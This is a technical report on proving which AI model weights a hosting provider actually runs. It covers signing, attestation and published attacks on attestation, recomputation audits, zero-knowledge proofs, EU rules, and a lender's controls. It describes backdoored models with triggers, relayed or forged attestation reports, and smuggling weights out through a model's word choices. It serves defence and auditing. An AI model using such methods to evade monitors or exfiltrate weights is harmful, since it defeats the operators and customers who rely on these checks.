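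An attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, showed both the value and the limits of provenance records. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and carried valid provenance records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those files had no records. A rule that rejected releases without provenance would have stopped the later batch but not the first. The records did help investigators work out how each release had been published.

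LiteLLM's attackers also published with stolen credentials, so the same rule could have stopped their versions if the project's genuine releases had carried records. It probably wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because a genuine build record could have listed the clean version of the source file that the attackers replaced.

Setting up provenance also takes work. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that found complex implementation and unclear communication were the main obstacles to adopting it.

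Independent rebuilding, which SolarWinds adopted after the attack, is the better defence against a compromised build machine, because an intruder would have to compromise two sets of machines in the same way. It works for conversion and quantization but not for training a large model, because a second run normally wouldn't reproduce the same weights.

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. A large training run combines results from thousands of chips, and the order can depend on which chip finishes first. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny difference spreads, and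 after many thousands of steps two runs that nobody tampered with can have different values for nearly every weight.

Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but this usually slows training. The second team would also need the same data in the same order and equivalent chips and software. Fogel and colleagues made their small experiments deterministic by running them on a single CPU thread. That works for a model with 14.2 million weights, but training one with 176 billion weights that way would take far too long.

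### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the datasets, the software and the licences. It doesn't detect tampering by itself. Its main security use is to help hosts respond when a popular base model turns out to contain a backdoor, because a host with good lists can quickly find every model derived from it.

A host can also enforce rules based on such a list. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a cluster of servers that read a model's bill of materials before admitting it. The cluster refused a validly signed model because its licence wasn't acceptable. The same mechanism could refuse a model with a banned ancestor, as long as the list is complete and true. The list will often be incomplete. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted in a Help Net Security article on open-weight models, point out that most of the Chinese models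 they looked at come without details of the training data.

When records are missing, software can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that compares two models for signs of a common origin. One sign is the geometry of the values that represent each token, which stays recognisable after fine-tuning. The tool is therefore good at exposing a relabelled copy but unsuitable for detecting a backdoor, because a poisoned copy of Qwen would still resemble other Qwen models.

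### Who signs, and who checks

Of the large model catalogues, Nvidia's NGC has the longest record of signing. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and customers can verify them with OpenSSF's free tool. Nvidia signs just before publication, so the signature covers the download but not what happened to the model earlier. This matters for models that began elsewhere, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a "signed" badge. The signature shows that the files are the ones Nvidia published, not that Meta made them.

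The public hubs are further behind. When OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its tool in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its makers intended. Sigstore hoped that hubs would verify signatures at upload and show the result on each model's page. A year later, in its report on the Cisco tool, Help Net Security still found that many open repositories offered little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Individual publishers can sign their own models, as IBM does with Granite models through Sigstore, though it calls the feature experimental.

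Little public evidence shows whether model files in the large cloud companies' catalogues are signed. Microsoft's published safeguards for Azure AI Foundry are mainly scans and behavioural tests. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models* notes that Microsoft tells customers to decide which model makers to trust. A signed hash would reveal any change to a file since its maker signed it, including kinds of tampering that scans are not designed to detect.

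A signature also does nothing unless somebody checks it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user, and presents an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The add-on verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. It acts only on programs that an operator has labelled, so if the operator forgets the label, the model isn't checked. Sigstore described the add-on as an early, alpha version.

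An attacker can also change a model after it is checked but before it is loaded. The flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library arose because the software checked a repository at one moment and loaded it at another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that in one case an attacker had about 0.3 seconds between the two to change a configuration file. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026. That check concerned malicious code, not signatures, but a host that verifies a model in shared storage and loads it an hour later gives an attacker much more time. The host can prevent this by verifying a private copy and loading that same copy.

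### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and Nvidia emphasise signing in their joint guidance of October 2026, which Scovetta (2026) announced on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports that the guidance tells companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour, using signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one the maker published. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. At the current rate of signing, this probably applies to a large share of open-weight models.

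The order makes sense because a hash lets one company rely on another's tests. If a laboratory spends months examining a model and publishes the file's hash, a host whose file has the same hash knows the findings apply to its copy. Without that match, the host may be serving a file that nobody has tested. According to the guidance, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without lowering its performance, so similar benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a matching hash.

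The companies' next release, Model Risk Bench, dealt with model behaviour and provided tools for testing models and reducing the risks they pose. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and other partners and launched it on 1 December 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*). If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia could do more for provenance by bringing its signing practice to a far larger collection of models.

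All these checks require the file, which the lender doesn't have. The lender could verify the signature on a manifest sent by its provider, but that wouldn't show which version the provider's servers were running. The manifest doesn't depend on what the servers have loaded, so a provider running the version with 0.3 could send the same one.

OPAQUE, a security company, has proposed a manifest standard that would lock weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. For now, the lender can ask whether its provider verifies the maker's signature every time a server loads the model, and whether the provider signs the copies it converts, but the lender can't check the provider's answers using hashes and signatures alone.

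## Proof that a remote server ran the stated model

A provider could prove in three ways which model its servers are running. The server's hardware could sign a statement of what it has loaded, which is called attestation. An auditor could rerun some of the requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the results. Or the provider could attach a mathematical proof to each answer.

### Attestation, step by step

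A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer where the hardware shields code and data from whoever operates the machine. On AI servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one server, can normally read and change everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor doesn't have. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs and the links between them, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

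With such a machine, the lender could check the model before sending an application:

1. While the confidential machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. That software hashes the model folder and refuses to load it if the result differs from an expected value.
3. The machine creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
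4. The lender sends a random number as a challenge.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement, the lender's number and a hash of the machine's public key. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
6. The lender checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the value published for this software and model.
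7. The lender encrypts the application so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The random number stops the provider from reusing a report it recorded before somebody changed the weights. *PRA-TLS* (2026) formally analyzes a similar protocol and finds no way to get a replayed or forged report accepted. Such an analysis doesn't cover the chip that signs the reports.

Attestation protects against altered weights only if the provider includes step 2, which is easy to leave out. The launch measurement covers the software present at start-up, which normally loads the weights from disk afterwards. If the software loads whatever model it finds there, the lender gets the same valid report whether the second weight is 0.4 or 0.3. The simplest remedy is to write the hash of the model's manifest into the software, which then refuses to load swapped weights. If an attacker also edits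 the expected hash, the launch measurement changes and the lender will notice. The expected hash should cover the system prompt as well as the model folder.

The maker of a closed model can publish this hash without publishing the weights. The lender couldn't recompute the hash, but it could confirm that other customers see the same value and that the value hasn't changed since last week.

An attestation report describes the machine at start-up. After that, the lender relies on the TEE to keep anyone from overwriting the weights in memory. Eclypsium carried out such an overwrite through a network processor.

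### A valid report from the wrong machine

A dishonest host could forward the lender's challenge to a machine running the stated model, return that machine's report, and then process the loan application on another machine with altered weights. Steps 3 and 7 are meant to prevent this by tying the report to the encrypted connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that, with ordinary web encryption, a valid web identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different machines.

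According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped such relays. The weakness affects Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

Other designs may resist relay attacks better. *Session Attestation* attributes some earlier relay attacks to stolen credentials that remain valid for many connections, and proposes binding the report to a single connection. *PRA-TLS* found no successful relay in its analysis, but its protocol checks an application on the client's side, and the lender needs to check a server.

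An ordinary gateway also defeats the arrangement, because it decrypts each request before forwarding it. The lender would have to connect directly to the confidential machine or find a gateway that forwards the application without decrypting it.

### Services and slowdowns

Google Cloud rents confidential virtual machines with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and Alibaba Cloud sells a confidential AI service called Confidential MaaS. Such services are mainly meant to hide the customer's data from the operator, which they can do without measuring the weights. A customer that also wants proof of which model ran has to ask which value in the attestation report would change if the weights changed.

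The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith tested one H100 on Google Cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026), and Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer B200.

| Hardware and model | Loss of throughput in confidential mode |
| --- | --- |
| One H100, Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% |
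| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | about 1% |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower figure. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication between chips. The server sends the GPU many small commands, and each one takes about 12.3 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one B200 test, the software issued about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which should add about 2.3 milliseconds (185 × 12.3 microseconds). The step time rose by about that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

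A 3% loss of throughput raises the cost of each token by about 3%, but a 39% loss raises it by 64% (1 ÷ 0.61). The low figures come from employees of Confidential.ai, although Nvidia reports similar ones. Neither study tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their machine with Secure Boot switched off.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since October 2025, researchers have broken attestation on server processors from both Intel and AMD.

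| Attack | Made public | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | The key behind Intel's reports |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host | Code running inside a confidential AMD machine |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | Forged AMD reports |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Software only | The secret behind the reports of an older AMD chip |
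| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit with a $159 device, plus control of the host | Forged Intel reports |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host, its firmware and a plug-in device | Forged AMD reports |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without knowing the encryption key. Chuang and colleagues placed a homemade device between the processor and a memory module of an Intel machine and recorded the traffic while the machine signed a report. From this they worked out the key that certifies such reports. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's system rated it as trusted.

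Someone with that key can use any computer to sign any report. The lender's provider could run the 0.3 version on an ordinary server and produce a valid report for the 0.4 version. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and passed attestation while running an LLM application with no protection.

No software update will fix this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the repair requires a new memory encryption engine inside the processor. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope.

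*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper and more direct attack. It uses a device that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The processors attacked evidently don't detect replayed memory, although Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware does. De Meulemeester's team used the dropped writes to take control of the tables that map an Intel machine's memory. They then started their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one, and the processor signed the false measurement. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

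Mior does much the same on AMD chips without a memory device. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers made the chip's security processor write to a graphics card instead of main memory during start-up. This left the table that records who may use each part of memory partly blank, so the host could rewrite its protections. The researchers then copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, calls the attack software-only, though it needs a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has.

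Fabricked, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, corrupts the same table by another route and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). StackWarp lets the host run code inside the confidential machine (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). An attacker could use StackWarp to change the weights after the machine has passed attestation.

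AMD has released updates for StackWarp and Fabricked, and planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior in December 2026. BadFuse may be harder to fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how the attack extracts a root secret through the chip's fuse controller, and an update probably can't replace a secret stored in fuses.

The attackers in these experiments already controlled the host. An outsider who has only stolen a password to the model storage can't carry out these attacks, so attestation would still stop the easier attacks on the weights. It is weakest against the company that owns the machine. If the lender's provider rents its servers from a large cloud company, forging a report would usually require help from inside that company or a break-in there. If the provider runs its own servers, it could forge its own report. Chuang and colleagues report that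 some services now verify a machine's location, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor who has the weights, the request and the provider's answer can run the model again to see whether it would have given that answer. This check, called recomputation, doesn't depend on the provider's hardware.

Honest runs differ slightly because the rounding effects that make two training runs diverge also occur when a model answers requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same Qwen model, with randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers when given one prompt 1,000 times.

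DiFR therefore doesn't require an exact match. It measures how far each token is from the one the auditor would have chosen. The model gives every candidate token a raw score. Many serving programs then add a random number to each one and pick the highest total:

total = raw score + T × random number

T is the temperature, which sets how random the answers are. If the provider and the auditor start their random-number generators from the same seed, both add the same random numbers, so nearly all the remaining differences come from rounding.

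Suppose the auditor's copy gives "approve" a raw score of 2.00 and "refuse" 1.40, T is 1, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.31 and 0.90. The totals are 2.31 and 2.30, so the auditor would have picked "approve". If the provider answered "refuse", the gap is only 0.01, and rounding on a different chip could explain it. If the two random numbers were swapped, the totals would be 2.90 and 1.71, and an answer of "refuse" would leave a gap of 1.19, far too large for rounding to explain.

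The auditor first runs the genuine model on several kinds of hardware and records the gaps to set a tolerance. The auditor then caps extreme values, averages the gaps over a batch of the provider's tokens, and flags the batch if the average is higher than honest runs produce. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It distinguished 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's working memory was stored at lower precision, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also detected 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank test often failed to do. On the largest model, normal differences between two types of GPU were big enough to hide a small change in temperature, unless the auditor used the same type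 as the provider.

The method adds nothing to the provider's costs. The auditor's costs are modest because a computer can check a finished answer three to five times faster than it can generate one. But the provider must let customers set the seed and must disclose how it picks tokens. No seed is needed when randomness is switched off, so anyone with the hardware can already check a host of an open-weight model this way. A dishonest host could evade this check by using the genuine model only for requests that switch randomness off.

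Recomputation has a big advantage over the outside tests in detecting backdoors, because the auditor can recheck real requests, including any that contain the trigger. If an altered model approves a loan that the clean one would clearly refuse, the token for that decision will show a large gap. The auditor has to look at the largest gaps as well as the average, since one bad token among thousands barely moves the average. Checking 1% of the traffic gives only a 1% chance of catching any one triggered request, and checking all of it would cost perhaps a fifth to a third as much as generating the answers.

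### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A provider can also send evidence from inside the model. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a compact form. The auditor recomputes the values and accepts small differences, up to one fixed limit for all models. Karvonen and colleagues say this limit was too loose to detect rounded weights. When they fitted a separate limit to each model, the same values worked well.

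The paper's own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's internal values by combining them at random into a few numbers. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest case, where the provider and auditor used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

Neither kind of fingerprint proves that the model chose the answer. An intruder on the provider's server could write "refuse", run the genuine model over that text, and send a matching fingerprint. Because this still requires running the genuine model, it wouldn't help a host that wants to save money, but it would help somebody who wants a particular loan refused. The check with a shared seed covers this case because it tests the choice of each token.

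### A second server inside the company

An outside auditor can't recompute a closed model's answers without the weights, but the company that serves it can. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate verification server, isolated from the main ones, that scores outgoing answers with the same seed-based method. It is designed to stop an intruder from smuggling out the weights by hiding them in the model's choice of words. It should also flag a server with altered weights, if the verification server's own copy is unaltered.

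For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of one (1 ÷ 0.005). The paper gives the false-alarm rate as less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A company making a million checks would get fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

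An internal check like this might also have caught Anthropic's 2025 token-selection bug sooner, but customers would have to trust the company's account of the results. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers.

### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The lender's provider would first publish a commitment to the weights 0.6 and 0.4, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. With each score, it would send a proof that the score came from correctly applying the committed weights to this applicant's data. A provider that used 0.3 as a weight could not produce a valid proof.

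One common kind of commitment uses polynomials. In the toy model, the 0.54 applicant's score is the sum of two internal values, 0.30 and 0.24. Multiply both by 100 and draw the line that equals 30 at x = 1 and 24 at x = 2:

f(x) = 36 − 6x

The provider commits to f by publishing its value at a secret point s, in a disguised form that allows checks but not reading. If a customer asks for the second value, the provider answers 24 and also sends a disguised value of

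q(x) = (f(x) − 24) / (x − 2) = −6

The division leaves no remainder because f(2) is 24. The customer then checks, on the disguised numbers, that f(s) − 24 equals q(s) × (s − 2). If s is 7, both sides are −30. If the provider had claimed 18, the value that a weight of 0.3 would give, the division would leave a remainder, so no polynomial q would fit.

A provider that knew s could cheat, because it would only have to make the equation hold at that one point. Such schemes therefore need a trusted setup, in which somebody creates s and then destroys it.

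A commitment stops the provider from changing its numbers later, but a provider that used 0.3 from the start could honestly commit to 30 and 18. A full zero-knowledge proof also covers every step from the weights to the answer, which makes it very slow for a large model. Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems. ZKTorch took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. The zkLLM system took 986 seconds to commit to the larger Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, which yields one token. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days (803 × 2,000 seconds).

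The lender is better placed than most customers because it needs only one word from the model. Thirteen minutes of computation might be acceptable for a large loan, if a model with 13 billion weights is good enough to make the decision.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the overhead by proving less. The provider commits to the model's internal values, arranged in a tree with one short value at the top, and the customer then checks the layers that matter most to the answer. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time. The customer's check needed no GPU and took 0.12% of the time required to run the model. In a speed test on a tree with about 16.8 million entries, one check took about 12 milliseconds.

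The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. A provider that cheated in an unchecked layer might escape detection, so the scheme protects against wrong answers only with some probability. Baser and colleagues also note that the commitment checks alone don't establish where the committed values came from. The scheme relies on a trusted setup and a published model, so as described it doesn't work with closed weights.

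### Choosing between them

| Method | Whom the customer must trust | Cost | Do closed weights stay secret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | The chip makers and whoever controls the machine | 1% to 3% of throughput if well tuned; 15% to 39% in other tests | Yes, unless somebody breaks the hardware |
| Recomputation | The auditor | Little for the provider; the auditor needs GPUs | Only if the maker runs the check or trusts the auditor with a copy |
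| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | 13 minutes or more per token for 13 billion weights | Yes |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever ran the setup | About 1% of running time | No |

For closed models, attestation is the only one of these methods that a provider could offer to outside customers at normal speed. The maker of a closed model also takes a risk by placing the weights on another company's confidential-computing machines. Skyfall, published alongside Mior, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. A host that obtained such a key could decrypt any weights stored on that disk.

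A customer of an open-weight host can combine attestation with recomputation, and the two fail for different reasons. Someone who forges a hardware attestation report still can't make the altered weights produce the same tokens as the originals. The lender could ask for a report on every connection and have an auditor rerun a few hundred loan applications each month.

Each method compares what ran with the weights both sides agreed on. If the file had already contained ProjectDiscovery's $8 backdoor when the host and the customer agreed on its hash, the hardware would sign a correct report, the auditor's copy would respond to the trigger just as the host's did, and the proof would verify.

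## What laws, guidance and contracts ask of providers and customer firms

Providers can mostly choose whether to prove which weights they serve. The EU has binding rules on the security of high-risk AI systems and on technology suppliers to banks, but neither set of rules requires a provider to prove to a customer which weights its servers have loaded. Official advice on documenting AI systems at most suggests listing a hash.

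### A duty to resist tampering, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act treats credit assessment as high-risk, so its security rules will cover the lender's system. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires such a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Breaking into the model's storage and changing 0.4 to 0.3 would be such an attempt. Where appropriate, the safeguards must also address the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

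The article's wording fits some kinds of tampering better than others. A host that swaps in a cheaper model is not a third party, and an employee who bypasses a review process, as happened with Grok, arguably isn't one either. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or attestation. It leaves the choice of safeguards to whoever builds the system, who must match them to the circumstances and the risks.

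Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds a loan-sorting system around a hosted model may therefore have to meet the Article 15 duties itself, even though it can't inspect the model's weights.

The EU AI Act has one set of cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems and another for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in both.

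The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### What a bank must put in its contracts

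If the lender is an EU bank, it has had binding duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. The duties fall mainly on the bank, which must check its technology suppliers and write certain terms into their contracts. DORA doesn't mention model weights, but several of those terms could help address tampering with them, and the right-hand column below suggests how.

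| What DORA requires in the contract | How the lender could use it |
| --- | --- |
| A full description of the service and the conditions for subcontracting | To learn which company holds the weights |
| Help after an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance | To get server records after a suspicious change |
| Precise performance targets* | To set a minimum score on a fixed set of applications |
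| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service* | To hear about new weights or coarser rounding |
| Rights of access, inspection and audit* | To have an auditor compare the loaded model's hash with the maker's |

The terms with an asterisk are compulsory only for services that support a "critical or important function". The bank must assess whether a service does, and a model that decides on loans very likely does.

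The audit right comes closest to giving the lender a right to proof that nobody has tampered with the weights. It may be weaker in practice, because DORA lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other clients, and a hosted model has many. The lender might end up with an outside auditor's report, which would help only if that auditor had checked the weights.

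DORA also sets deadlines that a bank could struggle to meet without its provider's help. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) lists them. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report giving the root cause is due within another month. In August 2025, Anthropic took weeks to open an investigation into a fault in its servers, and a bank that used the service couldn't have found the cause alone.

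Supervisors can directly inspect technology companies that they have named as critical to EU finance. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*), but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock therefore has a directly supervised provider, while a bank that uses Anthropic's own API doesn't. Mark Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*.

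Britain has a similar scheme and named its first four companies, all large cloud providers, in July 2026. Financial firms there remain responsible for risks from their suppliers (National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*).

### Advice on what to list

In July 2026, the EU's financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, advised firms on the risks from advanced AI. Their statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), is mainly about attackers who use AI to find security flaws, not about attacks on the AI models that banks use. Some of its suggestions apply to both, such as keeping an up-to-date inventory that includes APIs and AI components, and checking security standards along the whole supply chain. Its annex of examples adds no requirements. The statement doesn't bind AI companies,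 but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* predicts that their financial customers will question them more closely because of it.

Advice on bills of materials is more specific about models. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It includes the model's version, its producer and a hash, which can be a hash of the weights. Anyone who compiles a bill without access to the model file should enter the hash as unknown, as the lender would have to do for a hosted model. The provider could supply the hash, but that wouldn't show which weights its servers had loaded.

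CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner bodies, covers software in general. It now includes a hash for each component, and says SBOM authors should state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. But it defines the hash for executable components and allows authors to leave out files that aren't code. Weights are numbers, not code, so a provider could follow this list and omit them, though that would be harder to justify under the G7 list.

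CISA also wants a new bill of materials for every software update. It acknowledges that this could overwhelm both providers and customers of cloud services, because those services change so often. It suggests APIs as one way to deliver snapshots. Its document creates no new requirements.

Both lists are useful to a customer firm mainly as a source of questions. If a provider won't disclose the hash of the model it serves, the lender can at least ask why, and whether anyone outside the provider knows the hash.

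### Seven measures for one lender

Suppose the lender sorts 1,000 loan applications a day, 250 days a year. One call to the model costs 1 cent, an hour of staff time $40 and an hour of a lawyer's time $300. These are round, illustrative numbers, so the costs in the table are rough.

| Measure | What it would notice | What it would miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned version | Nothing, but it avoids surprise updates | Tampering behind the fixed name | $1,600 for a week of retesting when the provider retires the version |
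| Daily test applications | Changes to ordinary decisions | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the tests | $500 a year for 200 calls a day |
| Logs of inputs and answers | Nothing at the time; later, which applicants a change affected | Which weights produced the answers | A few dollars a year for storage, plus the work of protecting personal data |
| Alarm on approval rates | A shift across many applicants | A few fraudulent approvals | $1,600 to build, plus time spent on false alarms |
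| Second model for large loans, with people settling disagreements | Wrong decisions that the second model doesn't share | Small loans; flaws common to both models | About $17,000 a year |
| Fallback | Nothing, but it lets the lender drop a suspect model | A failure that hits both systems | $2,600 a year for two people to test it for a day each quarter |
| Contract terms | Problems that the provider finds and reports | Problems that the provider hasn't found or conceals | $6,000 for 20 hours of a lawyer's time |

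Pinning means requesting a fixed version by name. A lender that used a name whose underlying model changes, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", would have to check after every update whether the new model still made acceptable decisions. Anthropic promises that the weights behind each model ID stay fixed, but other parts of the serving stack can still change, so the lender needs its daily tests even with a pinned version.

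The choice of test applications matters more than the number. If applicants' incomes and repayment records are spread evenly between 0 and 1, changing the second weight from 0.4 to 0.3 alters one decision in 12, or about 17 of 200 randomly chosen tests. A much larger share of the tests can reveal the change if the lender chooses cases near the cutoff. An applicant with a repayment record of 0.5 loses 0.05 points, so anyone with that record who used to score between 0.50 and 0.55 now fails. The set should also include applicants just below the cutoff, in case somebody raises the scores.

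A language model may answer the same borderline application differently on different days, so the lender should record how much the results vary over a few normal weeks before it sets an alarm, or use a statistical test made for this purpose. It should also replace some of the applications regularly so that a dishonest provider can't learn to recognise them.

The lender could detect the same change from its approval rate, without any test calls. If applicants were evenly spread, approvals would fall from about 500 a day to about 417. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 16 (√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so an alarm set at three times that amount would almost certainly go off on the first day. An advertising campaign that attracted poorer applicants could also set it off. The daily tests can tell the two causes apart because the test applicants stay the same unless the lender replaces them.

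Neither measure would do much against a fraudster with a backdoor. Five extra approvals a month would go unnoticed among roughly 10,500, because that total varies by about 70 by chance. Breaking the figures down by broker could help if the fraud came through one broker. If half of a broker's applications are normally approved, 20 approvals out of 20 in a month would happen by chance about once in a million months. But a lender that tracks hundreds of brokers needs a strict threshold to avoid investigating too many whose high approval rates are due to chance.

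The second model is the best defence here against a backdoor, because it processes the real applications, including those that contain the trigger. Suppose 50 applications a day are for large loans and the two models give different answers on five of them. Reviewing those five at 20 minutes each would take people 100 minutes a day. Reviewing all 50 would raise the cost to about $167,000 a year. Reviewers should decide before they see either model's answer, so that they don't simply follow it.

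This works only if the two models are independent. They should have different makers, since two models derived from the same poisoned base could share its backdoor, and the requests shouldn't pass through the same gateway, since its operator could edit both answers. A fraudster who knew the limit could also avoid the check by asking for slightly less. Having the second model check ten random small loans a day would make this only slightly riskier, because each small loan would have about a 1% chance of being checked.

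The lender would need a log to find the applicants whom an altered model had wrongly refused, although the log wouldn't detect the alteration itself. Each entry should record the complete request, the answer, the time, the settings and the model name the API returned. If the model is open-weight, an auditor could later rerun the suspicious cases on a clean copy.

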